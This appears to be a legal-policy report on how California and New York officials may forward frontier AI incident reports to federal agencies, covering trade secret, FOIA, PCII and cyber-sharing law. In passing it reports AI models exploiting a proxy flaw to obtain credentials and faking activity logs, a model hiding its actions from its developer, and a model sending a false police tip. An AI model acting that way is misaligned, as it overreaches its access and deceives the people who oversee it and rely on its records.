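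The most promising basis for a claim in California is the state's Uniform Trade Secrets Act. It protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under the Act, a "person" who can misappropriate a secret includes a government agency. A person misappropriates a secret by disclosing it without consent when they know, or have reason to know, that they had a duty to keep it confidential. An official who posted a summary on a public website would know about the duty, but the state could argue that an accidental posting is not misappropriation.

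The state's immunity for discretionary decisions would be a poor defense if it sent a report to a mistyped email address, because that mistake doesn't involve weighing options. Before suing for damages, the developer would usually have to file a claim with the state within six months.

A developer whose report was disclosed would have a harder case in New York, which has not adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The developer would have to sue under the courts' own rules on trade secrets or for negligence. It would bring a damages claim in the Court of Claims, generally after giving notice within 90 days. The state is immune from liability for officials' discretionary decisions. Even for a purely clerical error, the developer would have to show that the state owed it a special duty, beyond its duty to the public at large.

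The RAISE Act's requirement to take "all reasonable precautions" with documents about internal use looks like such a duty. But section 1427(2) bars reading the act to create a private right to sue over a violation, and the state would argue that a negligence claim based on that requirement amounts to such a suit. Section 1424 helps the developer a little because it preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so a claim that would have existed without the act should survive.

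The legislature has sometimes given DFS more explicit protection. *N.Y. Financial Services Law § 405* shields the superintendent and the staff of the department's fraud unit from civil liability for publishing official reports, unless they acted fraudulently or in bad faith. The RAISE Act has no similar clause for its office. This omission does not prove that the office is liable, because the ordinary immunities apply without such a clause.

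A federal lawsuit would rarely help. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by a state, and states are generally immune from damages claims in federal court.

### Whether disclosure could be a taking

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the rule also binds states. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property for this purpose. Monsanto had given the EPA test data on its pesticides to get permission to sell them. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and could publish some of it.

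The justices asked whether Monsanto had a reasonable expectation that the data would stay secret, and the answer depended on when it had submitted them. From 1972 to 1978, federal law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so using or disclosing those data in breach of the guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, the law specified how the EPA could use and disclose companies' data, so a company that applied for a permit anyway could not claim a taking when the EPA did so. Monsanto also had no claim for data submitted before 1972, because the law did not guarantee confidentiality then, although Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed on that point.

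SB 53 and the RAISE Act resemble both the 1972 and 1978 laws. They promise developers that the public will not get their reports, but also give notice that the state may share reports with other parts of government. A developer can therefore reasonably expect the state to keep a report from its rivals, but not to keep an incident report from the FBI. A transfer under the sharing clause is also unlikely to destroy the secret, since the FBI would keep it confidential and would not compete with the developer.

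A developer could answer that it never agreed to this bargain. Monsanto chose to seek a permit, but a frontier developer must report an incident even if it wants nothing from the state. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state the ingredients of each brand, even though the law warned them that the state could publish the lists. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for a share of the crop. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous chemicals.

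Developers would argue that AI models are more like raisins, and states would argue that they are more like pesticides. The states have the better argument for models that might help someone make a weapon. But the comparison matters much less when a state sends a report confidentially to one federal agency than when it publishes the report, because publication is what made the tobacco law so damaging.

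A developer has a stronger expectation of confidentiality when the sharing clause does not cover a document. California's clause omits internal-use summaries, so a developer there has good reason to expect that Cal OES will not pass them on. If Cal OES sent one to a federal agency without other authority and the agency published it, the developer could argue that the state had broken the kind of promise that mattered in *Monsanto*. That argument would be weaker in New York, whose clause expressly allows the office to share summaries.

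A careless leak is a weak basis for a takings claim, even if it destroys the secret. Courts generally treat an official's accident as a tort, and find a taking only when the government intended the harm or its authorized action predictably caused it. If a clerk mistypes an address, then, the state mainly faces an ordinary damages claim. But it could have to pay the secret's market value if it deliberately published a summary, and that could be a very large sum for an unreleased frontier model.

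## What happens to a report's confidentiality in federal hands

When a federal agency receives an incident report, the report becomes a federal record that anyone can request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The agency can refuse if one of the act's nine exemptions applies, and at least one will usually cover the sensitive parts. But the exemptions do not stop a regulator from using the report against the developer.

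Two other federal laws offer stronger protection. One covers information about the security of critical infrastructure, and it can apply even when a state requires the developer to write the report. The other covers technical details of cyber threats, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

FOIA applies to records that an agency has obtained and controls, whoever wrote them. Stamping a report as state property on loan to the FBI would probably not keep it outside FOIA. Federal judges consider whether the sender meant to keep control, but also whether the agency read the document, relied on it and filed it, as an agency responding to an incident will have done.

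The agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016, it has also generally had to foresee some harm from releasing a document before withholding it. The state exemptions do not let the agency withhold a report, because FOIA's Exemption 3 covers only records that a federal statute keeps secret.

### Confidential commercial information

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a "person". The definition of a person excludes federal agencies but not states, so a report can qualify whether it comes from Cal OES or the developer.

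The leading case on what "confidential" means is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual stores received in food stamp payments. Lower courts ordered the department to release the figures because it had not shown that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether information provided without that assurance can also be confidential.

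A developer will usually meet the first condition, except for facts it has published. The assurance is harder to show for a forwarded report, because the developer gave the report to a state, which cannot make promises on the FBI's behalf. The three-sentence undertaking would help in either state, because the federal agency itself agrees to keep the report confidential.

Parts of a report may not count as "commercial". In 2023, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered a request for details about companies that supplied a drug for federal executions. It held that information must be commercial in itself, and that it does not qualify just because releasing it would harm a company's business. A description of a developer's monitoring tools would probably qualify. A sentence reporting that a model hid its actions is less certain to qualify, although the same court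 has treated safety data on artificial eye lenses as commercial because manufacturers needed the data to get their products approved.

### Law enforcement records

FOIA Exemption 7 covers records that an agency compiled for law enforcement, if their release would cause one of six listed harms. A state report can qualify once the FBI puts it in an investigative file, even if it was originally written for another purpose. The FBI can withhold the report while its release could reasonably be expected to interfere with enforcement proceedings, but that protection usually ends when the case does.

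The protection for confidential sources lasts longer. It expressly includes state agencies that provide information in confidence, and in a criminal investigation it covers both the source's identity and the information provided. The Supreme Court held in *Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993) that the FBI cannot presume that every source expected confidentiality. A state office should therefore mark the report as provided in confidence.

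CISA will rely on Exemption 7 less often because it does not investigate crimes. But in 2015 the D.C. Circuit held that the exemption could cover a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) protocol for shutting down mobile networks in an emergency, because releasing it could endanger lives. CISA could make a similar argument for a report describing how someone used a model to help plan an attack.

An employee's name is not commercial information, so Exemption 4 does not cover it, though other exemptions protect personal privacy.

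### Who receives notice before release

Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan issued in 1987, requires agencies to notify a "submitter" before releasing information that may be confidential and commercial. The submitter can object, and an agency that rejects the objection must explain why before it releases the information.

The order's definition of a submitter expressly includes state governments, so Cal OES is a submitter when it forwards a report. The Justice Department's rule, which applies to the FBI, covers anyone who provides information "directly or indirectly", so the developer is very probably a submitter too. But an FBI records officer who sees only a letter from Cal OES might notify only Cal OES, which has no commercial secret at stake and no duty under SB 53 to tell the developer.

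The state can prevent this by marking the commercial passages, naming a contact at the developer and asking the agency to notify both the state and that contact. If the state removes the developer's name, the agency may not know whom to notify. The state office should then ask the agency to contact it first. When the agency does, the office can forward the notice to the developer.

A developer whose objection fails can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act to stop the release. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that that Act lets courts review the agency's decision, but that neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act gives a company a right to sue.

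### The Trade Secrets Act

FOIA's exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, often removes that choice by making it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or certain financial details "to any extent not authorized by law". Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and lose their jobs.

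Courts have held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least as much as FOIA's Exemption 4. If a passage is confidential commercial information, a federal agency therefore cannot choose to give it to a journalist. If no FOIA exemption applies, FOIA requires the release, and the act allows it as a disclosure authorized by law.

A regulation can also authorize disclosure, but the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler* that the regulation must rest on a power Congress granted for that purpose. The general statute that lets departments manage their own records was not enough. By contrast, CISA has a specific statutory power to exchange information about cyber risks, so it could probably warn a victim about a flaw even if the warning revealed something about the developer's operations.

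The act does not apply to state officials or to most employees of federal contractors. It also does not stop an agency that lawfully holds a report from using it to regulate or sue the developer. Prosecutions are rare, so the act's main effect is to give agencies a reason to refuse requests and developers a basis for lawsuits.

### Whether a compelled report can be "voluntary"

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 created a stronger protection, which CISA administers through the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program. It covers voluntarily submitted information. An incident report does not seem voluntary, because state law requires the developer to file it.

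Section 671 of Title 6 of the U.S. Code, however, defines a submission as voluntary if it occurs "in the absence of such agency's exercise of legal authority to compel" it. The agency is DHS, CISA's parent department and the only federal agency the program covers. If Cal OES chose to send the report, DHS did not use a legal power to get it, so the submission meets this definition.

The department's rules support this reading. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006) defines a submission as voluntary if DHS did not compel it, and allows it to come from a state government. The statute excludes information submitted during "regulatory proceedings", but the rules limit those to proceedings in which DHS decides the outcome, so a filing with a state office does not count as one.

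CISA also requires the submitter to attest that it is not sending the information "in lieu of compliance with any regulatory requirements", according to its fact sheet *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program* (2024). A state official can truthfully attest to this, because the developer has already complied by filing with the state, and the state has no duty to send the report to CISA. The official could not attest to it if the submission was meant to replace a report that someone still owed.

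A court would very probably accept a forwarded state report as voluntary. This should remain true after CISA's rule under the 2022 cyber incident reporting act takes effect, provided CISA does not use its compulsory powers to obtain the state's copy.

### Which incidents concern critical infrastructure

The subject of the report is a more serious obstacle. U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) limits the protected information to nonpublic facts related to the security of critical infrastructure or "protected systems". Critical infrastructure means systems so vital that losing them would debilitate the country's security, economy, or public health or safety. A protected system is one that directly or indirectly affects the viability of a critical infrastructure facility.

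A report that a model broke into a power company's network easily qualifies. The definition includes computer-based attacks and similar conduct that harm interstate commerce or threaten public safety, even if nobody committed a crime. A report of a flaw in software that hospitals use could also qualify, even if nobody had exploited the flaw yet.

A report that a model deceived its developer in a test environment probably does not qualify, unless the deception reveals a weakness in a system that critical infrastructure depends on. A theft of model weights falls between these cases. The state could argue that a leading developer's systems are themselves critical infrastructure, but a company can belong to the information technology sector without every system it owns being vital to the country.

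### How a state claims the protection

The state must send the report to CISA's PCII Program Office or to an official the office has authorized to receive it. A report sent to the FBI or an ordinary CISA mailbox does not qualify. The state must also attach a statement that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects protection under the 2002 act, and a signed certification that the information is not customarily public.

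The report is protected as soon as the office receives a proper submission, without waiting for CISA's approval. If the paperwork is defective, the office has 30 days to tell the submitter, who then has 30 days to fix it. For an electronic submission, the statement can follow within a reasonable time, so an official can email the report during an emergency and complete the claim afterwards.

### What PCII status prevents

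Section 673 of the U.S. Code (2024) exempts the information from FOIA. If it was submitted in good faith, the section also bars its direct use in a civil lawsuit without the submitter's written consent. Federal officials may otherwise use or disclose it only for the act's purposes, such as protecting infrastructure and issuing warnings. There are exceptions for criminal investigations and prosecutions, and for disclosure to Congress and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

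The program's rules also forbid using the information for "collateral regulatory purposes" without the written consent of both the program manager and the submitter. CISA could therefore give a bank regulator details of a flaw so banks could fix it, but the regulator could not use the report to penalize a bank for an unrelated failing. An official who knowingly discloses protected information without authority can face up to a year in prison. The developer cannot sue to enforce the act because section 674 creates no private right of action.

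When a state sends the report, the state is the submitter, so it holds the right of consent. The developer has less control than if it had submitted the report itself. A developer that fears civil lawsuits may therefore prefer to submit the report to CISA itself, even if the state plans to send a copy.

PCII status could also complicate the state's own enforcement. Under the rules, direct use in a civil action includes use of copies that the submitter keeps. Read literally, this could require California's Attorney General to get Cal OES's written consent before using its copy of a report in a lawsuit against the developer. But the act preserves a state's right to use information it obtained independently, and a report filed under SB 53 fits that description. Cal OES can remove any doubt by recording its consent when it sends the report.

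The protection does not cover every copy of a report. If the FBI received the same report directly from Cal OES, only the ordinary FOIA exemptions and the Trade Secrets Act would protect the FBI's copy.

### Whether the 2015 sharing act is in force

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects technical information about cyber threats. It was due to expire in September 2025. It has since lapsed twice, during the government shutdown that autumn and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

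The act's current extension runs through 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the extension to a stopgap measure. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a blog post published on 23 November, still gave 11 December as the expiry date.

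The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun floor debate on it by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Congress may pass another short extension, but a state office should not plan on one.

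Under its expiry clause, the act continues to protect information shared while it was in force. So Cal OES can rely on the act for anything it sends by 11 December, even if the act then lapses. New York's office will have no reports before 1 January 2027, so it can use the act only if Congress renews it.

### Whether a state may share under the act

Section 1501 of the U.S. Code includes state governments and their departments in its definition of a "non-Federal entity". The Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* allows such an entity to share a "cyber threat indicator" with the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

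Because Congress expressly included state governments, those words probably remove a state-law prohibition on Cal OES sending the technical parts of an internal-use summary, which SB 53's sharing clause omits. But they do not necessarily give Cal OES a power that California's legislature withheld. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court was reluctant to read a federal telecommunications law as freeing cities from limits set by their own state. Cal OES would have a stronger case if it could also cite Cal-CSIC's state authority to share information about cyber threats.

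The act can also protect parts of New York's emails to federal agencies, which the state's inter-agency exemption does not cover. Under section 1503, indicators that a state shares are exempt from state records laws. While the act is in force, New York could therefore withhold the part of an email that described a software flaw, but not the part that gave an official's opinion of the developer.

### Which parts of a report are cyber threat indicators

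A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several features of a threat, including a security vulnerability, a method of exploiting one or of defeating a security control, and the actual or potential harm from an incident. A threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm a system or its data. That definition does not require a human attacker, so it can cover a model acting on its own.

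Most of a minimal incident report would not qualify, because its date, legal reasons and answer about internal use do not identify a technical threat. The short description might qualify if it explained the harm or how the intrusion occurred.

A detailed report on the July hack would contain much more. The flaw in OpenAI's proxy was a security vulnerability, and the way the models obtained credentials was a method of defeating a security control. The faked activity logs could count too, if the logs helped protect the system from unauthorized access or alteration. An explanation of why training had made the models behave this way generally would not count, unless someone needed it to identify the threat.

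A model's instructions for making a pathogen are not a cyber threat indicator. The act also does not cover an assessment of catastrophic risk merely because it mentions hacking.

The state should put the indicators in a separate attachment so the recipient can tell which information the act protects. Before sending the attachment, the state must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat.

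### What the 2015 act prevents

Section 1504 of the U.S. Code requires federal agencies to withhold indicators from the public "without discretion". It also limits their use of indicators to purposes that include protecting computer systems, responding to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. Those crimes include computer fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets, so the FBI could use an indicator in most of the cases an AI incident is likely to produce.

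The act forbids federal and state governments to use indicators to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement actions, though indicators can still inform new cybersecurity rules. Federal agencies must also stay within the list of permitted uses, even when the conduct they want to punish is unlawful. The list does not include ordinary consumer protection cases, so the Federal Trade Commission could not use an indicator as evidence that a developer had misled customers.

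The act does not expressly ban the use of indicators in private lawsuits. A plaintiff could not get them through FOIA, but could still ask a court to order the developer to hand over its own records.

For a state that wants to limit circulation, the act's main drawback is that federal procedures must ensure that indicators reach seven parts of the government: the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The provision that lets a sender place restrictions on a nonfederal recipient does not bind federal agencies. Details of an unrepaired flaw could therefore reach many more people than the state intended.

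The act also lets the "originating" entity designate an indicator as its proprietary information. Cal OES can do this for a developer only with the developer's written authorization, which the developer could give by email.

### Comparing the protections

| Protection | Stops public release? | Stops regulatory use? | Stops use in civil suits? | Limits onward sharing? | What the state should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
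| FOIA Exemption 4 | Usually, for confidential commercial information | No | No | No | Mark the commercial parts and get an assurance of confidentiality |
| FOIA Exemption 7 | Yes, if release would cause a listed harm | No | No | No | State that it is providing the report in confidence |
| Trade Secrets Act | Yes, unless another law authorizes release | No | No | Yes, unless another law authorizes the sharing | Identify the trade secrets |
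| PCII | Yes | Yes, for collateral purposes without consent | Yes, for direct use without the submitter's consent | Yes, with exceptions for criminal cases and Congress | Send the report to the PCII office with the statement and certification |
| 2015 sharing act | Yes, for indicators | Mostly | Not expressly, but it limits federal agencies' uses | Only by purpose, since seven parts of the government receive the indicators | Separate the indicators, remove unrelated personal data and send them to CISA's designated channel before the act expires |

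The state must usually claim these protections when it sends the report. FOIA's exemptions apply without a label, but a records officer reading the file years later may not recognize an unmarked trade secret. The state can claim more than one protection for a single submission. For example, it could send a report on an attack against a hospital network to the PCII office and put the indicators in a separate attachment for CISA's threat-sharing channel.

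### Whether federal sharing will make developers less candid

Developers could object that they will report less if their reports may reach federal investigators. A company might decide that a borderline event falls below the reporting threshold, or describe a clear incident in as few words as possible. In the 1990s, a presidential commission found that infrastructure owners were similarly reluctant to share confidential business information with the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*.

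The usual reply is that both states require developers to report incidents and can penalize a large frontier developer that fails to, by up to $1 million per violation in California. A developer that hid an incident would also risk a whistleblower exposing it.

This reply is right about clear incidents, but it does not cover most of the useful information. A developer can legally file only the four required items and leave out technical details and near misses. The penalties are also small compared with the consequences of a federal prosecution, and they apply only to large frontier developers.

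Aviation provides the best evidence that people report more when they do not fear punishment. In 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a program for reporting near misses. Pilots were wary of reporting to their own regulator, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. The program has received more than two million reports.

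Denmark is a closer comparison because its reporting was compulsory. A 2001 law required air traffic controllers to report safety problems, but promised them confidentiality and protected them from punishment for most mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law made all three changes at once, so we can't tell from the increase which mattered most. The comparison is also limited because controllers report their own mistakes and may fear for their jobs, while a developer's report goes through company lawyers.

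The evidence from cybersecurity is weaker. The 2015 sharing act gave companies strong legal protections, but these do not guarantee that companies will share. In 2024 the DHS inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through the department's automated system had fallen by more than 90 percent between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major participant had stopped contributing. Industry groups argue that legal protection is still necessary. According to Federal News Network, they warn that a Treasury program for finding and fixing software flaws depends on the act. But these groups want the act renewed, and the article gives no figures on whether sharing fell when the act lapsed.

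Federal sharing will probably reduce the detail in reports more than their number. In aviation, NASA widely circulates what it learns, so the promise that mattered was a limit on punishment. A state cannot promise that federal prosecutors will ignore a report, and neither PCII nor the 2015 sharing act would stop them from using one to investigate a computer crime. But Cal OES could announce that it will claim those protections for any qualifying technical details a developer adds voluntarily. The developer would then have less reason to fear that describing a software flaw would help a regulator bring an unrelated case against it.

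## Sending a report when no agreement exists

Neither state's sharing clause requires an agreement with a federal agency, so an official can lawfully share an incident report by phone or email without one. Cal OES probably has no such agreement. A few web and news searches on 4 December 2026 found none covering AI incidents, though an unpublished one could exist. The searches did not cover DFS, so they don't show whether New York has one.

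An agreement would save time in an emergency because it would name the people who send and receive reports and settle how they must protect them. It could not make forwarding automatic in California, because SB 53 requires Cal OES to strongly consider four risks whenever it transmits a report, and a promise to send the FBI everything would skip that step. Ziosi and colleagues, one of whom has since joined Cal OES, list how to sort incident information among the design choices California is making as it implements SB 53.

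### California's cybersecurity center

California already has a center, Cal-CSIC, where state and federal cyber staff are supposed to work together. Section 8586.5 of the Government Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires it to be made up of representatives from 16 named organizations, including the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Secret Service and the Coast Guard. The section also requires Cal-CSIC to coordinate closely with a DHS cyber center whose work CISA now does, and to share cyber threat information it receives from private companies.

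State agencies run the center day to day. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025), a report to the Legislature, describes four "core" partners: Cal OES, the Department of Technology, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol. It describes the FBI and CISA as outside partners. Between July 2023 and June 2024, the center issued 111 cyber advisories, and its analysts often worked beyond standard hours to answer requests. Its 2023–24 budget proposal included 14 more positions, before SB 53 gave the center AI reports to handle.

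The center hosts the AI reporting portal. The Cal OES web page that links to the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, invites developers and members of the public to submit reports "confidentially" and names no federal recipient. The FBI is represented at the center, but a developer would not learn that from the page.

### Whether federal members see reports automatically

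An FBI agent with a seat in Cal-CSIC should see an AI report only after Cal OES decides to transmit it, even though the agent could argue that no transmission is needed because the FBI belongs to Cal-CSIC, which already has the report. Developers file their reports with Cal OES, not with every organization represented in one of its units. Cal OES's duty to weigh the risks of a transfer would also mean very little if federal members could read each report as it arrived.

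The agent's argument is harder to accept because the University of California, the community colleges and the California Utilities Emergency Association also have seats at Cal-CSIC. If a seat brought access, the utilities association could read a confidential account of a developer's security, although SB 53's sharing clause does not list utilities as recipients. Lawmakers also wrote Cal-CSIC into statute in 2018, seven years before SB 53, so they cannot have chosen its members with AI reports in mind.

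The case against automatic access is strongest for internal-use summaries. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, limits these to "personnel with a specific need to know", and having a permanent seat in a cyber center does not establish such a need.

The portal's settings determine what federal members can see in practice, so Cal OES should give logins only to named state employees. Showing a report to the FBI's representative in person should count as a transfer, so Cal OES should weigh the four risks beforehand and record its decision.

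A report could also spread through Cal-CSIC's other systems without anyone deciding to send it. According to the 2025 report to the Legislature, the center was setting up an incident tracker that combines data from several sources, and it was sharing the data with fusion centers around the state. Cal OES also describes an automated exchange of threat indicators open to all of the center's partners. If an analyst copied details of a flaw from an AI report into either system, they might reach local police, private companies and federal agencies at once, so Cal OES should keep AI reports out of both.

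### What Cal-CSIC's own statute adds

Section 8586.5 gives Cal OES some authority, separate from SB 53, to share information about cyber threats only. This matters for internal-use summaries, which SB 53's sharing clause does not cover. Suppose a developer's summary mentions that an unreleased model found an unrepaired flaw in software that hospitals use. Because this is cyber threat information from a private company, Cal-CSIC could probably warn CISA about the flaw.

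The developer would object that SB 53's confidentiality rule is newer and more specific than Cal-CSIC's general instructions. Cal OES can address most of that objection by sending only a description of the flaw, without the rest of the summary, to the CISA team that handles such flaws. Section 8586.5 also supports this approach, because it requires Cal-CSIC to preserve "business confidentiality" when it shares information.

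The section does not cover a summary about a model's knowledge of pathogens or its attempts to deceive its developer, because neither is a cyber threat in the ordinary sense. In those cases, Cal OES still has to either ask the developer to contact the federal agency or find another legal power to send the summary.

### AB 979 and the state's AI playbook

A 2025 amendment to section 8586.5, AB 979, could cause problems for an official who uses the wrong channel. It became law on 3 October 2025, according to AGORA's *California AB 979* (2025), four days after SB 53. The amendment requires Cal-CSIC to write a "California AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook" by 1 January 2027.

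The playbook will tell companies how to share information about AI threats and vulnerabilities with the state. Companies that sell AI services to the state will have to disclose known threats in those services. Other companies may take part voluntarily.

Cal-CSIC must consult a similar playbook that CISA published in January 2025, which encourages companies to share information about AI threats with the federal government and one another. Under California's more restrictive version, Cal OES may pass shared information about cyber threat indicators or defensive measures only to state employees and state contractors whom it has approved. This rule applies "notwithstanding any other law" and has no exception for federal agencies, even those represented in Cal-CSIC, which will run the playbook.

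The restriction should not apply to incident reports, because developers file them under SB 53, not the playbook. Suppose a developer that sells AI services to the state reports an incident through the SB 53 portal and describes the same software flaw in a playbook submission. Cal OES may send the incident report to CISA, but an official who attached the playbook submission to the same email would break the law.

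The confusion would be worse if the playbook listed the SB 53 portal as one of its channels. A developer could then argue that anything in the portal that describes a cyber threat must stay within the state. Cal-CSIC can prevent this by giving the playbook a separate form and stating that the playbook does not govern incident reports. It should also advise companies to send urgent threats directly to CISA, since Cal OES may be unable to forward them. As long as the 2015 sharing act remains in force, Cal OES could argue that federal law overrides the restriction, but an official should not have to rely on that argument during an emergency.

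### New York's existing contacts

DFS regularly deals with federal agencies over cyber incidents, but under laws that concern banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, requires the firms it licenses to report many cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. DFS and the Federal Reserve supervise many of the same institutions, including New York branches of foreign banks, so their staff already have reasons to talk when one is attacked. DFS has had a cybersecurity division since 2019.

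The laws behind that cooperation do not cover AI reports as such. Section 110 of the Insurance Law lets the superintendent share confidential documents with federal regulators and law enforcement if the recipient agrees to keep them confidential, but it is meant for supervising insurers, and a frontier developer is not an insurer. The Banking Law's confidentiality rules similarly concern the department's examinations and investigations of financial institutions. When the New York office sends an incident report to the FBI, it should therefore cite only the RAISE Act's sharing clause.

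The office can still ask its colleagues in DFS's cybersecurity division whom to call at the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FBI. The division should have those contacts, and the office can ask for them without revealing anything about a report.

One incident could produce documents under both sets of laws. If a model acting without instructions emptied accounts at a New York bank, the bank would have to notify DFS under Part 500, and the developer would have to file an incident report under the RAISE Act. DFS might receive both within hours of each other. It should keep them in separate files, because different statutes control who may see each one, and a federal bank regulator may already have the bank's version.

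Two New York state bodies also have regular contact with federal agencies. The Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services helps local governments respond to cyberattacks, and a 2025 law requires local governments and public authorities to report cyber incidents to the division within 72 hours. The State Police run the New York State Intelligence Center, where analysts exchange information about crime and terrorism with federal agencies. Neither the 2025 law nor the center's ordinary work covers reports from AI developers, but the RAISE Act lets the office send an incident report to either body. The office should get a promise of confidentiality from them too, since the act doesn't restrict what they may do with their copies.

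### Fusion centers, the FBI, CISA and MS-ISAC

A fusion center is an office where state, local and federal staff pool information about threats. California has one state center and five regional ones. SB 53 lets Cal OES send an incident report to the state center if that center is an "appropriate" recipient. The sharing clause does not cover local agencies, which run the regional centers. If an FBI analyst works in a regional center, Cal OES should send the report to the analyst's FBI address, not the center's shared mailbox.

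Fusion centers also have many users, which makes them a poor place to send a detailed report. In 2020, hackers broke into a web company that served police agencies and fusion centers, and activists published about 270 gigabytes of the stolen files. The centers' federal staffing is uncertain. In July 2025, DHS planned to cut its intelligence office, which posts staff to fusion centers, from about 1,000 people to 275. DHS paused the plan after police groups objected.

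An FBI field office is a better place to send a report when a person may have committed a crime. The FBI has field offices in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Sacramento and San Diego, and in New York City, Albany and Buffalo. Each has staff who investigate cybercrime and a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, who is the obvious contact if someone has used a model to make a pathogen. State and local officers who serve on FBI task forces could quickly find the right agent, but Cal OES should assume that anything it tells them has reached the FBI.

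CISA's state coordinator is the natural contact for incidents that threaten other companies' systems. Section 665c of Title 6 requires CISA to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator for each state, and the job includes helping federal and state bodies exchange threat information. Because CISA shrank from about 3,400 employees to about 2,400 during 2025, a state official should check that someone holds the post and ask whom to contact at night.

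The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) is the route officials are most likely to misuse. It belongs to the Center for Internet Security, a private nonprofit, but it may feel like part of the government because state and local governments have long used it to exchange warnings about cyberattacks. CISA used to pay for much of its work but ended the funding agreement on 30 September 2025, and MS-ISAC now charges for membership. In May 2026, Cal OES was offering California's public bodies free enrollment, sponsored by Cal-CSIC.

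Neither state's sharing clause covers a private nonprofit. Sending an incident report to MS-ISAC could also waive California's public-records exemption, because the nonprofit's staff are members of the public. A state could use MS-ISAC to spread a general warning it wrote itself, provided the warning contains nothing confidential from the report.

| Route | May Cal OES send a full incident report? | May the New York office? | Best use |
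|---|---|---|---|
| FBI or DHS representative in Cal-CSIC | Yes, after a decision to transmit | Very probably, but its own contacts will usually be quicker | Finding the right federal team quickly |
| FBI field office | Yes | Very probably | A suspected crime |
| CISA state coordinator | Yes | Very probably | A threat to other organizations' systems |
| State-run fusion center | Yes, if it is an appropriate agency | Yes | Reaching analysts who already work with federal staff |
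| California's regional fusion centers | No, but Cal OES may send it to a federal employee who works there | Probably | Finding a local contact |
| MS-ISAC | No | No | Spreading a warning without confidential details |

### A minimum procedure

An official without an agreement can protect a report reasonably well with one phone call, two emails and a log entry. The call should come first and contain nothing confidential. It could be as simple as this:

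> I work for the New York office that receives AI incident reports. We have one that may involve a computer intrusion. Who should receive it, who covers for that person, and can your agency agree in writing to keep it confidential?

The official should get the agency's phone number from its website and invite the agency to call back through the state's main switchboard, because each side needs to verify the other's identity. In September 2015, an FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee to warn that Russian hackers had entered its network. The switchboard sent him to the help desk, where a technician was not sure he was really from the FBI and did not return his later calls. The committee's leaders learned of the intrusion about seven months after the first call.

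Federal staff now have another reason to doubt an unexpected message. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which Anthropic did not detect until late September. An email that claims to come from Cal OES and describes a rogue AI could look like another false message from an AI unless the recipient is expecting it.

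After the call, the official should ask the recipient to accept the confidentiality undertaking by email, but should not wait for a reply if people are in danger.

The official sends the report in the second email, after removing anything the recipient does not need. For an intrusion like the July hack, CISA would need the technical details but not an account of how the developer trains its models. The official should encrypt the file and give the recipient the password by telephone.

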